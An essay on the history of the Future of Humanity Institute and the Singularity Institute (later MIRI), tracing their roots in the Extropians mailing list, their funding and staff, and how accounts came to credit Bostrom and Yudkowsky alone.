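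Yudkowsky replied within two hours, signing as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. Hughes had written that the singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and Yudkowsky asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He also denied that believing in the singularity made people careless about danger, and recalled that he had probably had "the most worried outlook" in an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology.

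Hughes had also suggested that the technically skilled meant to save themselves while everyone else perished. Yudkowsky answered that he could think of only two people who had agreed with this, and gave den Otter as an example. He said that such people had no interest in working with a group, so singularity communities soon marginalised them.

In the version of the essay dated 1 March, Hughes conceded that, among beliefs in a coming millennium, the singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument". That concession is missing from the passages Yudkowsky quoted in January. Hughes kept the sentence about Extropians dismissing catastrophes.

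In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small American think tank to promote the ethical use of technology to expand human abilities. Through it, transhumanists could take part in policy debates without speaking for a movement. It did not give Bostrom a salaried research group, which he found at Oxford in 2005.

### James Martin's gift

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about FHI by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), Bostrom learned that a businessman named James Martin planned to fund research on the future. He heard this from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

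Martin made his money in information technology. He wrote more than 100 books, lived on his own island in Bermuda and produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. He saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century" with many connected problems, and an institute studying the long-term future suited that view. Nothing in the accounts of FHI's founding suggests that he belonged to a transhumanist group.

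Former staff of the institute tell a more dramatic version, in which the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for donors and Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough calls this "FHI lore" and warns in a footnote that it is second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, but says there was no single turning point.

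The dinner may well have taken place, but as an explanation it reduces a process involving Savulescu, a fundraising office and a donor with plans of his own to one brilliant conversation. Ough also calls the dinner lore in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a shorter article for the magazine *Asterisk*, but a reader could easily remember the story without that qualification.

In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in its history until then. The gift established the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of institutes that mostly worked on more specific problems than FHI did, and most of the money had nothing to do with Bostrom. FHI's task within the school was to look for long-term issues that cut across the institutes. Its first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years.

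The institute's final report, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), gives the amounts. Sandberg worked there almost from the beginning and admits that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but nobody outside the institute has published as much detail. The table shows the institute's main sources of money, excluding research grants such as those from the European Union.

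| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through his school | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The school's programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The £1.3 million includes later extensions of the first grant. Even if all of it came from the 2005 gift, FHI received less than 2% of what Martin gave. That was still a large sum by the standards of the Singularity Institute, which had recently appealed for a $10,000 matching fund to pay Yudkowsky. More important, a university was now paying people to think about the far future, and they did not have to ask mailing list readers for money.

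### Who worked there

Sandberg was one of the first researchers Bostrom hired. He had founded a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph, and Bostrom remembered him as one of the more thoughtful regulars in the movement's online discussions in the mid-1990s, along with Hal Finney and Robin Hanson. He also had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Members of the philosophy faculty interviewed him in Oxford in July 2005, and he started work the following January. He and Bostrom lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the period.

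In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. At least two of the four, Bostrom and Sandberg, came from the Extropians list. But Bostrom could not simply hire his friends. According to Sandberg, outsiders from the faculty sat on the appointment panels, and candidates had to be able to produce work that other academics understood.

Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson are weaker evidence that the network founded the institute. Ough calls Drexler an "early hire", but Sandberg, his colleague, says Drexler joined in 2011. Drexler had spoken at the Extropians' first conference in 1994 and was a major figure in their world, but he arrived six years too late to shape FHI's beginnings. Hanson was a research associate, a looser connection than a job. But his 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploaded minds, which was also the theme of his 1994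 article in *Extropy*.

Uploading moved from the lists to the university sooner than AI did. In May 2007 FHI held a workshop on copying the working structure of a brain into software, which its researchers called whole brain emulation. The new name sounded less like science fiction than "uploading." The following year Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical plan that treated uploading as a series of engineering problems in scanning and computing.

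Other essential parts of the institute came from outside the network. FHI developed inside and alongside the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed. The centre had opened in 2003, and the two shared a building until 2021. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked at the centre, helped set up the institute and brainstormed names for it. Savulescu was sympathetic to human enhancement, but he had come to it through medical and practical ethics.

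Toby Ord, another of Bostrom's early choices, was a computer scientist turned philosopher whose interest in existential risk owed little to cryonics or Ayn Rand. He was moved by Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give the price of the coat to save a distant one. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and in 2009 he helped found the charity Giving What We Can. Effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, began partly with this charity and later brought FHI much of its money.

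### Why AI came late

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced four research programmes on its first web page, while the site was still under construction. One was about global catastrophes, and two were about enhancing human abilities and what people thought of doing so. The fourth covered future technologies and human transformation. Although FHI is known for its work on AI, the only mention of AI was in the description of this fourth programme, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing.

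The institute planned to study how technology might "transform the human condition", the kind of research the Declaration had called for in 1998. A member of the WTA would have found the programme familiar, although the word "transhumanism" does not appear on the page. Half the programmes were openly about changing human beings, but Bostrom had presented this interest as research questions, which a philosophy faculty could accept more easily than a manifesto.

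FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, in which it and the Uehiro Centre studied the ethics of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. The European Union funded the project from 2006 to 2008. FHI had to deliver the results it had promised, but the grant also supported people who could spend some of their time on other questions.

The institute published a lot for its size. According to Sandberg, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, with another 32 papers in preparation. Excluding the unfinished papers, that is 88 works in 21 months, or roughly one a month for each of its four research staff. The count may include work by associates, and Sandberg does not break it down by subject.

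He does explain why much of it was on subjects the institute considered secondary. Money was short, and researchers felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Some took on less relevant work "just to pay the bills". Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment in which a member of the institute worried that private donors would see this work, conclude that FHI lacked focus and refuse to give the unrestricted money that would have fixed the problem.

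Sandberg is inconsistent about how important AI was in the early years. In one chapter he calls it a major focus "since the earliest days". In another he says members had discussed the danger for many years, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research" before 2009. The second description fits the web page and the early projects better. Both could be true if members often discussed AI but seldom published on it.

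The change began in 2009, when Bostrom started writing a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the original project and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, the work on enhancement was ending. The academic debate had settled into fairly fixed positions, and Bostrom's group thought enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe.

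FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and gave participants an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at the conference. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of AI safety in 2011 and 2012. The Martin School's second round of funding, for research on the social effects of future technologies, also began in those years.

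Ough connects the change to the end of an "AI winter", a period of slow progress and low interest in the field. Progress in machine learning probably made it easier to recruit people and find an audience. But by Sandberg's dates, Bostrom's chapter was already growing in 2009, before the advances of the 2010s, so the change apparently came mainly because he found more to say about the problem than he had expected.

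For about its first four years, FHI worked chiefly on human enhancement rather than AI risk, though Bostrom had warned about AI since 1998. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute worked on AI from its founding in 2000, but began by trying to build it. Histories that pair that founding with FHI's opening in 2005 make the two institutes sound more alike than they were.

### Links with the Singularity Institute

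Personal ties between the two institutes began before the second was founded. In May 2004 Sandberg, then science director of the organisation Eudoxa, endorsed the Singularity Institute in its first bulletin. In the statement that Emerson printed, Sandberg described the institute's research as an attempt to answer the mathematician Steve Smale's question about the limits of human and artificial intelligence. He also praised it as one of the few organisations studying how to design a system's motivations so that it behaves as intended. He called this issue one of "great practical and ethical importance" but did not mention extinction.

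That October Bostrom joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board, as did Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler. Bostrom was advising Yudkowsky's organisation a year before he had one of his own. The appointment shows that he and Yudkowsky were willing to be publicly associated six years after their argument over whether to choose an AI's values. Advisers may do little, however, so Bostrom may not have influenced the organisation's research.

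In November 2006 FHI helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future. The institute counted it as outreach. Hanson and Yudkowsky became its main writers, and in 2008 they used it to continue their old dispute about the speed of an AI takeoff. Yudkowsky also published long series of essays there on how people reason badly. The blog later became Hanson's personal blog, and Sandberg describes it as the seed of LessWrong.

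LessWrong therefore grew out of both institutes. Many of its early readers had followed Yudkowsky from SL4 to a blog backed by Oxford's FHI, and from there to LessWrong. The blog brought FHI readers that a philosophy department would not normally reach, and gave Yudkowsky an audience beyond SL4.

The collaboration became more academic in 2008. FHI organised a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, with AI as one of several subjects. Yudkowsky was among the speakers, and James Hughes also attended. The same year Bostrom, FHI's director, and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Bostrom chose Yudkowsky, his old correspondent from the lists, to write the chapter explaining the danger of AI to an academic audience. Bill Hibbard had attacked a draft of the chapter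 two years before.

Ough writes that one of FHI's workshops brought together "hitherto disparate thinkers" such as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was certainly new to university conferences, but he and Bostrom had been arguing by email for a decade, as Ough recognises in the longer book chapter.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a paper together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for a Cambridge handbook. Sandberg dates it to 2011 and cites it mainly for its discussion of the moral status of digital minds. Ough sees it as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academic life. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, so having a co-author at Oxford mattered. However, Oxford University Press had already published his views on AI risk in the 2008 chapter, which was more directly about the danger.

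In December 2012 FHI held a conference in Oxford on the effects of general AI, right after a meeting of the conference series that Ben Goertzel had founded. Sandberg's report includes a photograph of people from FHI and Yudkowsky's institute discussing future plans together over breakfast afterwards. In 2015 Armstrong joined Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues in writing *Corrigibility*, a paper on how to design an AI that lets people correct it.

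### Independent witnesses?

The institutes' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a careful group is three times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A second warning from a group that had reached its view separately would triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second group had merely repeated the first, the chance would stay at 25%.

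The two institutes were far from fully independent of each other. Their founders had encountered the idea of superhuman AI in the same small movement, read many of the same people and, from 1998, tested their arguments on each other. Bostrom advised one institute before founding the other, and Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter in FHI's first major book on catastrophes. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", and does not claim that it discovered the problem separately. His examples are the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, early forms of which Bostrom and den Otter had put to the Extropians.

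Nor did Bostrom and Yudkowsky simply repeat each other's views. In December 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be wicked, while Yudkowsky wanted one as soon as possible and trusted it to find the right values, so Bostrom cannot have borrowed his warning from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky came to share the concern about two years later, after giving up his belief in an objective morality. He had heard Bostrom's objections by then, so his change of mind was not fully independent, but he had strong reasons to resist it, having founded an institute to build a superintelligence.

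FHI and the Singularity Institute also had separate funders during FHI's early years. Martin and the European Union paid for most of FHI's work, while the Singularity Institute depended on the Atkinses, Edwin Evans, Peter Thiel and a few others. No single patron could therefore have bought the same conclusion from both. This changed later, when Open Philanthropy gave large sums to each.

Oxford brought FHI some outside scrutiny, though less of it reached the work on AI than the university's name might suggest. Faculty panels judged the people FHI hired and referees judged its papers, but most of the early papers were not about AI. The institute's later surveys of AI researchers were a better check, because they asked people who had never belonged to the movement. According to Sandberg, the experts agreed on little. In the survey Katja Grace led in 2017, they did give a non-trivial probability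 to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but by then *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller and some of them had presumably read it.

The two institutes are best counted as one source for the original warning and as two partly separate groups that examined it. To find a fully separate source, one has to go back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who wrote about machines surpassing people decades before the first issue of *Extropy*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could learn from that work but could not have influenced it.

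## How did a group's history come to be told as the work of one or two people?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued with each other on the Extropians list long before either was well known, yet a newspaper reader in 2025 could learn about both men without hearing of the Extropians. Critics of the founder-centred account say it is the usual one. Descriptions of how the two institutions began go back to 2005, so their claim can be checked.

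### Seven accounts of two foundings

The Singularity Institute described its own founding on its "About" page in 2006. Outsiders described it in an encyclopedia article of November 2005, which a blog copied under the title *Yudkowsky*; in a sceptical wiki's article called *LessWrong*, which survives in a copy from 2021; and in a 2022 wiki entry on the EA Forum. For the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the sources are the web page on which it announced itself, Sandberg's final report, and Ough's chapter in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

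| Institute | Source | Year | Who gets the credit | Extropians in the account of the founding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | *Yudkowsky* | 2005 | Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky | Yes, the two met on their list |
| Singularity Institute | The institute's "About" page | 2006 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky | No |
| Singularity Institute | *LessWrong* | 2021 | Yudkowsky | No, but they appear later in the article |
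| Singularity Institute | EA Forum | 2022 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky | No |
| FHI | Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Bostrom and the James Martin School | No |
| FHI | Sandberg | 2024 | Bostrom, Martin, his school and the Uehiro Centre | No |
| FHI | Ough | 2025 | Bostrom, Savulescu and Martin | Yes, as a group that Bostrom and Sandberg belonged to |

Only one of the seven, the wiki article, gives all the credit to one person, Yudkowsky. It is mostly hostile to him, so his critics as well as his admirers have given him sole credit. The article names SL4 and the Extropians list among the places LessWrong's first readers came from, but does not connect either list with the institute.

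Leaving out the group is much more common. Five of the seven accounts never mention the Extropians when they explain how an institute began. The accounts did not get steadily worse, though. The 2005 article leaves out Sabine Atkins, but the EA Forum entry includes her again because it drew on the institute's own page.

Seven hand-picked texts cannot show how often people tell the story each way. Coverage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, such as DT Next's profile and one of Penguin's pages, gives Yudkowsky more credit than the reference works do. Such descriptions probably reached far more people than a wiki entry. The critics are right that the group is usually missing and that some widely read accounts credit one man, but the reference works mostly credit more people.

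### What Sandberg left out

Sandberg's silence is the most surprising, because he was an Extropian himself. Under the heading "How did this come about?" he describes Martin's money and enthusiasm, the Martin School under its director Ian Goldin, and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre. The word "Extropian" appears nowhere in the report's 92 pages.

Sandberg's account does contain traces of transhumanism. It includes a photograph of him on a 2023 panel about the subject and another of James Hughes at the 2008 conference, but doesn't say who Hughes was. Sandberg also writes that FHI was often "not the only early actor" and that it kept up a "broad network of intellectual associates", many of whom did most of the work of building new fields. Near the end, he says relevant research can happen "in emerging networks that only later become organized". This fairly describes the mailing lists, but only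 readers who already knew about them would recognise it.

His question was also narrower than it sounds, because he was explaining how an institute with no track record and no obvious academic discipline got money and rooms at Oxford. Martin's involvement explains most of that. The Extropians help explain why Bostrom and Sandberg wanted such an institute, which the report hardly discusses.

### Yudkowsky on his own past

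Much of what people know about Yudkowsky's youth comes from a series of posts he wrote in September 2008, which LessWrong now groups as "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reading the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle at nine and learning to see the world as a long fight between inventors and the people who tried to stop them. He thought that anyone who spoke of technology's risks as well as its benefits was either seeking applause or hoping to regulate it out of existence.

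Yudkowsky's outlook first began to change in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. His "fellow technophiles" argued that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and some imagined unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that intelligent life itself might not survive. He then decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he could carry on with what he had already planned.

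*Raised in Technophilia* names Pournelle, the population theorist Paul Ehrlich, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and Robin Hanson, but none of the fellow technophiles Yudkowsky argued with. It mentions the debate but gives readers no way to look it up. This was probably the debate about runaway nanotechnology that Yudkowsky mentioned to Hughes in 2002. If so, other transhumanists played an essential part in the story, since he saw the danger while arguing with them.

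The omission matters more in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's account of how he turned to Friendly AI. In 2000 he still believed that any superintelligence would find out what was right and do it. Then, he wrote, he had "one tiny lonely thought", that perhaps some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He did not dismiss it, because he was a perfectionist and because he was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably did not want to die. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project Atkins might regret supporting. He therefore began working out how to give an AI a morality to fall back on, and found that doing so in detail made him better at the problem.

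Yudkowsky was less alone in this idea than he suggested. In December 1998 Bostrom had told him that people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to survive. Bostrom was imagining a conflict between survival and morality, whereas Yudkowsky was imagining a world without any moral truth. But both ideas give weight to people's wish to live whether or not an objective morality supports it, a position Yudkowsky had rejected in 1998. He may have forgotten the exchange, or he may have needed two years to reach the point on his own. The post mentions only that his earlier view developed after "some debate".

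Yudkowsky's way of writing about himself also leaves other people out of the history. He calls his former selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000" and describes them in the third person, which makes a long quarrel among several people read like a disagreement between his older and younger selves. For years, he told readers on his homepage to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That was fair warning about his opinions, but it also steered readers away from the messages in which Bostrom, Brown and den Otter were answering him.

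Yudkowsky presents himself in these posts as stubborn, slow and nearly disastrous, so vanity does not explain them well. He wrote them that way to show how a clever person can defend a bad belief, and he didn't need to describe everyone else involved to do that. It would also have been unkind to name the people whose remarks he now thought foolish.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising in late 2002 that he was not ready to build an AI. Some of the people left out of the group's history replied in the comments. Goertzel said that trying to understand the problem before building anything was "theoretical AI research", which plenty of academics did. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, told Yudkowsky that his was "just one small group out of many". Another reader cited a message Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002 and wondered whether it came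 before or after his change of mind.

The later book version of the essays leaves out this discussion and shows small signs of editing. In the current text of *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's 2000 self thinks of Atkins as paying for "MIRI", a name the institute did not adopt until 2013.

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 essay on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had figured out its contents "using the null string as input". Programmers call an empty piece of text a null string, so he meant that nobody had needed to persuade him. He was complaining about researchers who noticed a danger only after he had argued them into it. He may well have worked out many of the essay's technical points alone, but the remark is wrong as a history of how he came to worry about AI. For two years, he resisted arguments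 that other people gave him.

Yudkowsky openly acknowledged the group while he belonged to it. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he introduced the Extropians by name to someone *Fortune* had interviewed. He wrote that many members had talked about getting in touch but that "actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people", so he was doing it himself. At seventeen, he already saw himself as the one who acted while the others talked. By the end of August 1999 he was telling the list that many of its members were "naive technophiles". When Finney replied that plenty of them did not believe in runaway AI, Yudkowsky explained that he mostly meant those who expected nanotechnology to bring them presents. The next day he asked the list how to start a nonprofit.

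### Profiles need a main character

Magazine writers have their own reasons to begin with one person. In 2015 *The New Yorker* published a long profile of Bostrom, and Ough opens his account of Bostrom's life with a scene from it. In the scene, set in 1989, a teenage Bostrom takes a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and has what the magazine called "a euphoric insight into the possibilities of learning and achievement". Ough says such moments are rare in real life but accepts this one.

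The scene explains why Bostrom began to study so hard, but not why he came to worry about machines. His correspondence from the 1990s is better evidence for that. But a mailing list is hard to turn into a scene, because people sit alone in different cities and type at different hours. It is easier to picture a forest clearing, or the dinner at which Bostrom supposedly charmed James Martin.

Reporters also write about the people they can visit. Ough first visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter in the mid-2010s and found whiteboards, home-made keyboards and loose toy-gun pellets. By then the Extropians' arguments were in an archive of more than 100,000 messages, which few journalists on a deadline would read. Ough's chapter has a footnote listing the ingredients of Bostrom's vegetable smoothie, but it gives the transhumanists only a sentence about "vitamin-popping free spirits" and a footnote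 in which he admits that they "deserve a much fuller treatment".

Ough does, however, explain where the Extropians' name comes from, say that Bostrom joined them in the 1990s, and identify Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Drexler as members. Press interest in the group also predates press interest in either founder, since The Observer wrote about Max More and his plans for cryonic preservation in 1995. As Ough shows, a journalist with enough room can put one man at the centre and still mention where he came from, but the short biography on a publisher's page has no room for this.

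### A name that put researchers off

Some people wanted to distance their work from an embarrassing association. The clearest case is the Singularity Institute, which dropped the word "Singularity" from its name, although its staff were troubled by the association with Ray Kurzweil, which had little to do with the Extropians.

A member of staff raised the idea on LessWrong in *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, while the institute was still running the Singularity Summit. A possible supporter had sent the institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", skipped the summary and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological progress. The institute's argument was about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, and that could happen whether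 or not technology in general was speeding up. But Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had been a success in 2005, and most people now took the word in his sense. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought that kind of singularity was "a bit mental".

The institute had earlier benefited from its association with Kurzweil, who joined its advisory board in 2004 and helped launch its Summit in 2006. According to the 2005 encyclopedia article, the popularity of an earlier book by Kurzweil and one by Hans Moravec also helped the institute grow.

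Readers replied with dozens of suggestions. Several preferred "Center for AI Safety". Another suggestion was the I. J. Good Institute, after the statistician who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. One reader thought this name sounded the most prestigious, and it would have linked the institute to an academic rather than to transhumanism. Another reader said that a distinguished academic had dismissed the institute because of its name alone. One reader objected that a name change would be expensive and risky and that the case for it rested on anecdotes, and another feared losing donors who wanted AI to arrive sooner.

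The staff member had thought a name change within a year very unlikely, but the institute agreed to one when Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit in December 2012. The change was meant to stop people confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, without mentioning transhumanism. In its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI pointed to the bland names of respected places such as the Institute for Advanced Study and the Santa Fe Institute, and said the new name suited its growing interest in technical research.

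In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, LessWrong's discussion of the renaming, one reader was glad that newcomers would no longer meet "all kinds of weird initial associations". But the word "Singularity" had tied the institute to Vinge, the 1998 debate, the Singularitarian list and SL4, so people who first knew it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had one less clue to its origins.

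A month later MIRI opened a new website and said the design reflected its move away from "movement-building". Timelines describes the new name as part of a wider effort by Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, to make the institute more professional and improve its relations with AI researchers.

Michael Anissimov, the institute's public voice for most of the previous decade, had left in January. In *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) attributed Anissimov's departure to the sale of the Summit and "major changes" in how the institute communicated with the public. He also thanked Anissimov for helping him understand the history and culture of the institute's community. Someone who passed on that history had therefore left in the same month that the institute changed its name, though he continued to volunteer.

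The same newsletter promoted an essay on scientists who worried about the consequences of their work, such as Leó Szilárd, who kept the details of his nuclear chain reaction patent secret, and Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project. These scientists were respectable predecessors for a research institute. Muehlhauser was not suppressing the transhumanist past, though. A year earlier he had published his own history of the idea of AI risk, and he had also published a long dialogue with Goertzel.

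Bostrom distanced himself more directly from the Extropians, since he had helped found the World Transhumanist Association partly as a more respectable alternative to groups like theirs. He published this explanation himself.

### What a footnote can point to

Academics give credit through citations, and mailing lists are awkward to cite. The early Extropians list was closed to outsiders, as were most posts on the Singularitarian list. A scholar who wanted to credit an argument from the early 1990s would have needed its writer's permission or access to Max More's private files.

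In 2006 Yudkowsky was writing two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that Bostrom was editing, and asked for comments on the drafts. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Bill Hibbard complained that the chapter on AI used his 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines" as its example of technical failure. Yudkowsky admitted that he had chosen Hibbard because Hibbard's version was in print. The same preference for published work denied credit to Billy Brown, whose emails of 1998 and 1999 explained why built-in values might not last and were at least as relevant to the chapter's subject.

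The 147 footnotes in Sandberg's report cite a LessWrong comment, an Overcoming Bias post and a Twitter message, so he did not object to informal writing. For FHI members' early discussions of AI risk, he cites an old page on Bostrom's website. He never cites the Extropians list, where Bostrom told Yudkowsky in December 1998 that a superintelligence might be intelligent and wicked.

That same month Bostrom hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper about how to control a superintelligence. No such paper seems to have appeared. Had he finished it, people tracing the idea through footnotes could have started in 1999. Instead they usually start with his paper on existential risks, published in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The movement supplied both the discussion and the first place to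 publish it, but only the publication appears in reference lists.

A paper usually sets out definitions and answers objections, while den Otter's messages were scattered through a running quarrel. Bostrom's 2012 paper is therefore a better source for readers who want to understand why an AI might resist being switched off. But it is a mistake to assume that the idea was new when the paper appeared.

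### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how, when two scientists make similar contributions, the better-known one gets more of the credit and so becomes better known still. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose what they have.

Comparing how much credit people received is fair only if their contributions were roughly equal, and in most comparisons from this history they were not. Bostrom's books and nineteen years running an institute, for example, were a larger contribution than den Otter's emails. The three founders of the Singularity Institute are a better comparison, at least on the question of who founded it. By 2025 Yudkowsky was famous, and a newspaper could describe him as its only founder.

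A small difference in fame can grow into a large difference in credit, because many accounts have room for only one name. If Yudkowsky is only slightly better known than Brian Atkins, every writer who mentions just the best-known founder will still choose Yudkowsky. Copying makes things worse. To take invented figures, suppose that each writer who copies an earlier account has a 10% chance of dropping the less famous founder and that nobody ever puts the name back. After ten rounds of copying, the name survives in

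0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of accounts. In reality names do come back, as Sabine Atkins's did on the EA Forum, but only when somebody checks an original source.

Fame does not fully explain who was left out. The 2005 article already omits Sabine Atkins but includes her co-founder Brian Atkins, who was not famous either. Yudkowsky has given Brian Atkins more credit than some of Yudkowsky's biographers have. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies Atkins as the institute's first funder and gives him a part in the change of mind.

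Institutions can attract credit in the same way. Sandberg lists twelve basic concepts among those "originally invented at FHI", but by the dates in his own report, at least three are older than the institute. Bostrom discussed existential risk and differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, in 2002. His paper on astronomical waste, about the value lost when humanity delays settling space, came out in 2003, and Sandberg elsewhere correctly calls it a "pre-FHI" paper. Bostrom still gets credit as the institute's founder, but nobody looks for the people who discussed his ideas with him before 2005 once the ideas seem to have begun at Oxford.

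### Did anyone hide it?

To show that someone concealed the network, one would need evidence that they knew about it, that it mattered to the question they were answering, and that they acted to keep readers from finding out. A deleted draft passage, an instruction to staff or a false denial would be good evidence. Someone could also have simplified the history just because the text was short, its main subject was different or a source was careless. If so, they should mention the network freely when they have more space or a different question to answer.

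Bostrom published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* in 2005, the year he founded FHI. The paper begins with ancient stories about the search for immortality and later covers Max More, *Extropy* and the Extropy Institute. Bostrom wrote that the mailing list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He was therefore probably not trying to hide his connection with the Extropians. However, the paper reached a limited audience because it appeared in the movement's own journal, and its subject is transhumanism as a whole rather than who first worried about AI.

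The best reason for suspicion dates from January 2023, when Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a critic of his, was likely to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996. In it, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email himself, apologized and said that he completely repudiated it. Sandberg posted the apology on Twitter. Anyone connected with FHI now had an obvious reason not to draw attention to the old list, and Sandberg's report, published the following year, mentions neither the list nor the email.

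A motive is not proof, though, and there is also evidence against this explanation. Sandberg warned readers that his account was neither complete nor unbiased. Ough's chapter identifies Bostrom and Sandberg as Extropians and discusses the email at length, and Bostrom reproduces the chapter on his own website. Anyone could still search the archive that contained the email.

A writer may leave out a fact because the audience might hold it against them, which falls somewhere between hiding it and running out of room. FHI's first web page may be an example, since it set out a partly transhumanist programme without using the word. That would have been a sensible choice for a new institute in a philosophy faculty. But the page may equally have left the word out because it was describing an institute and not a movement, and nobody has produced a document that settles the question.

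The evidence about the Singularity Institute is clearer, because its staff discussed their reputation in public. During the debate over a new name, one reader said that organisations usually deal with an embarrassing associate by forgetting that he ever had anything to do with them, and admitted that this might not be the most honest course. The reader was an outsider talking about one man, and there is no sign that the institute applied the advice to the Extropians. MIRI has published a summary of its market research but not the full results, and Muehlhauser did not spell out the new communications strategy. The full results and the strategy would be the first places to look for a decision to play down the institute's origins.

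## Who has restored the network to the story, and what do they conclude from it?

Writers have been putting the Extropians back into the history of AI risk since at least 2012. Some admire the group and others think its influence is dangerous. They mostly agree about who knew whom, but disagree about whether that history is a reason to believe or dismiss the warnings about AI.

### Insiders and admirers

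Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, made an early correction in 2012 with *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe. He wrote that the ideas had changed gradually as people passed them on over many decades, rather than appearing "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men". When a reader asked whether this was worth his time, he replied that an accurate history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often somebody reaches the same conclusions independently.

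Muehlhauser used published lectures, articles and novels. The earliest is an 1863 essay in which Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine, and the latest is Vinge's 1993 article. Several of Muehlhauser's entries are much older than the versions the Extropians and their friends wrote.

| Idea | Version by an Extropian | Older version in Muehlhauser's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| A race to build superhuman AI | Clemmensen, 1996 | Cade, 1966: a nation with such a machine would soon dominate the rest |
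| Badly specified goals | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, 1947: machines that must guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist |
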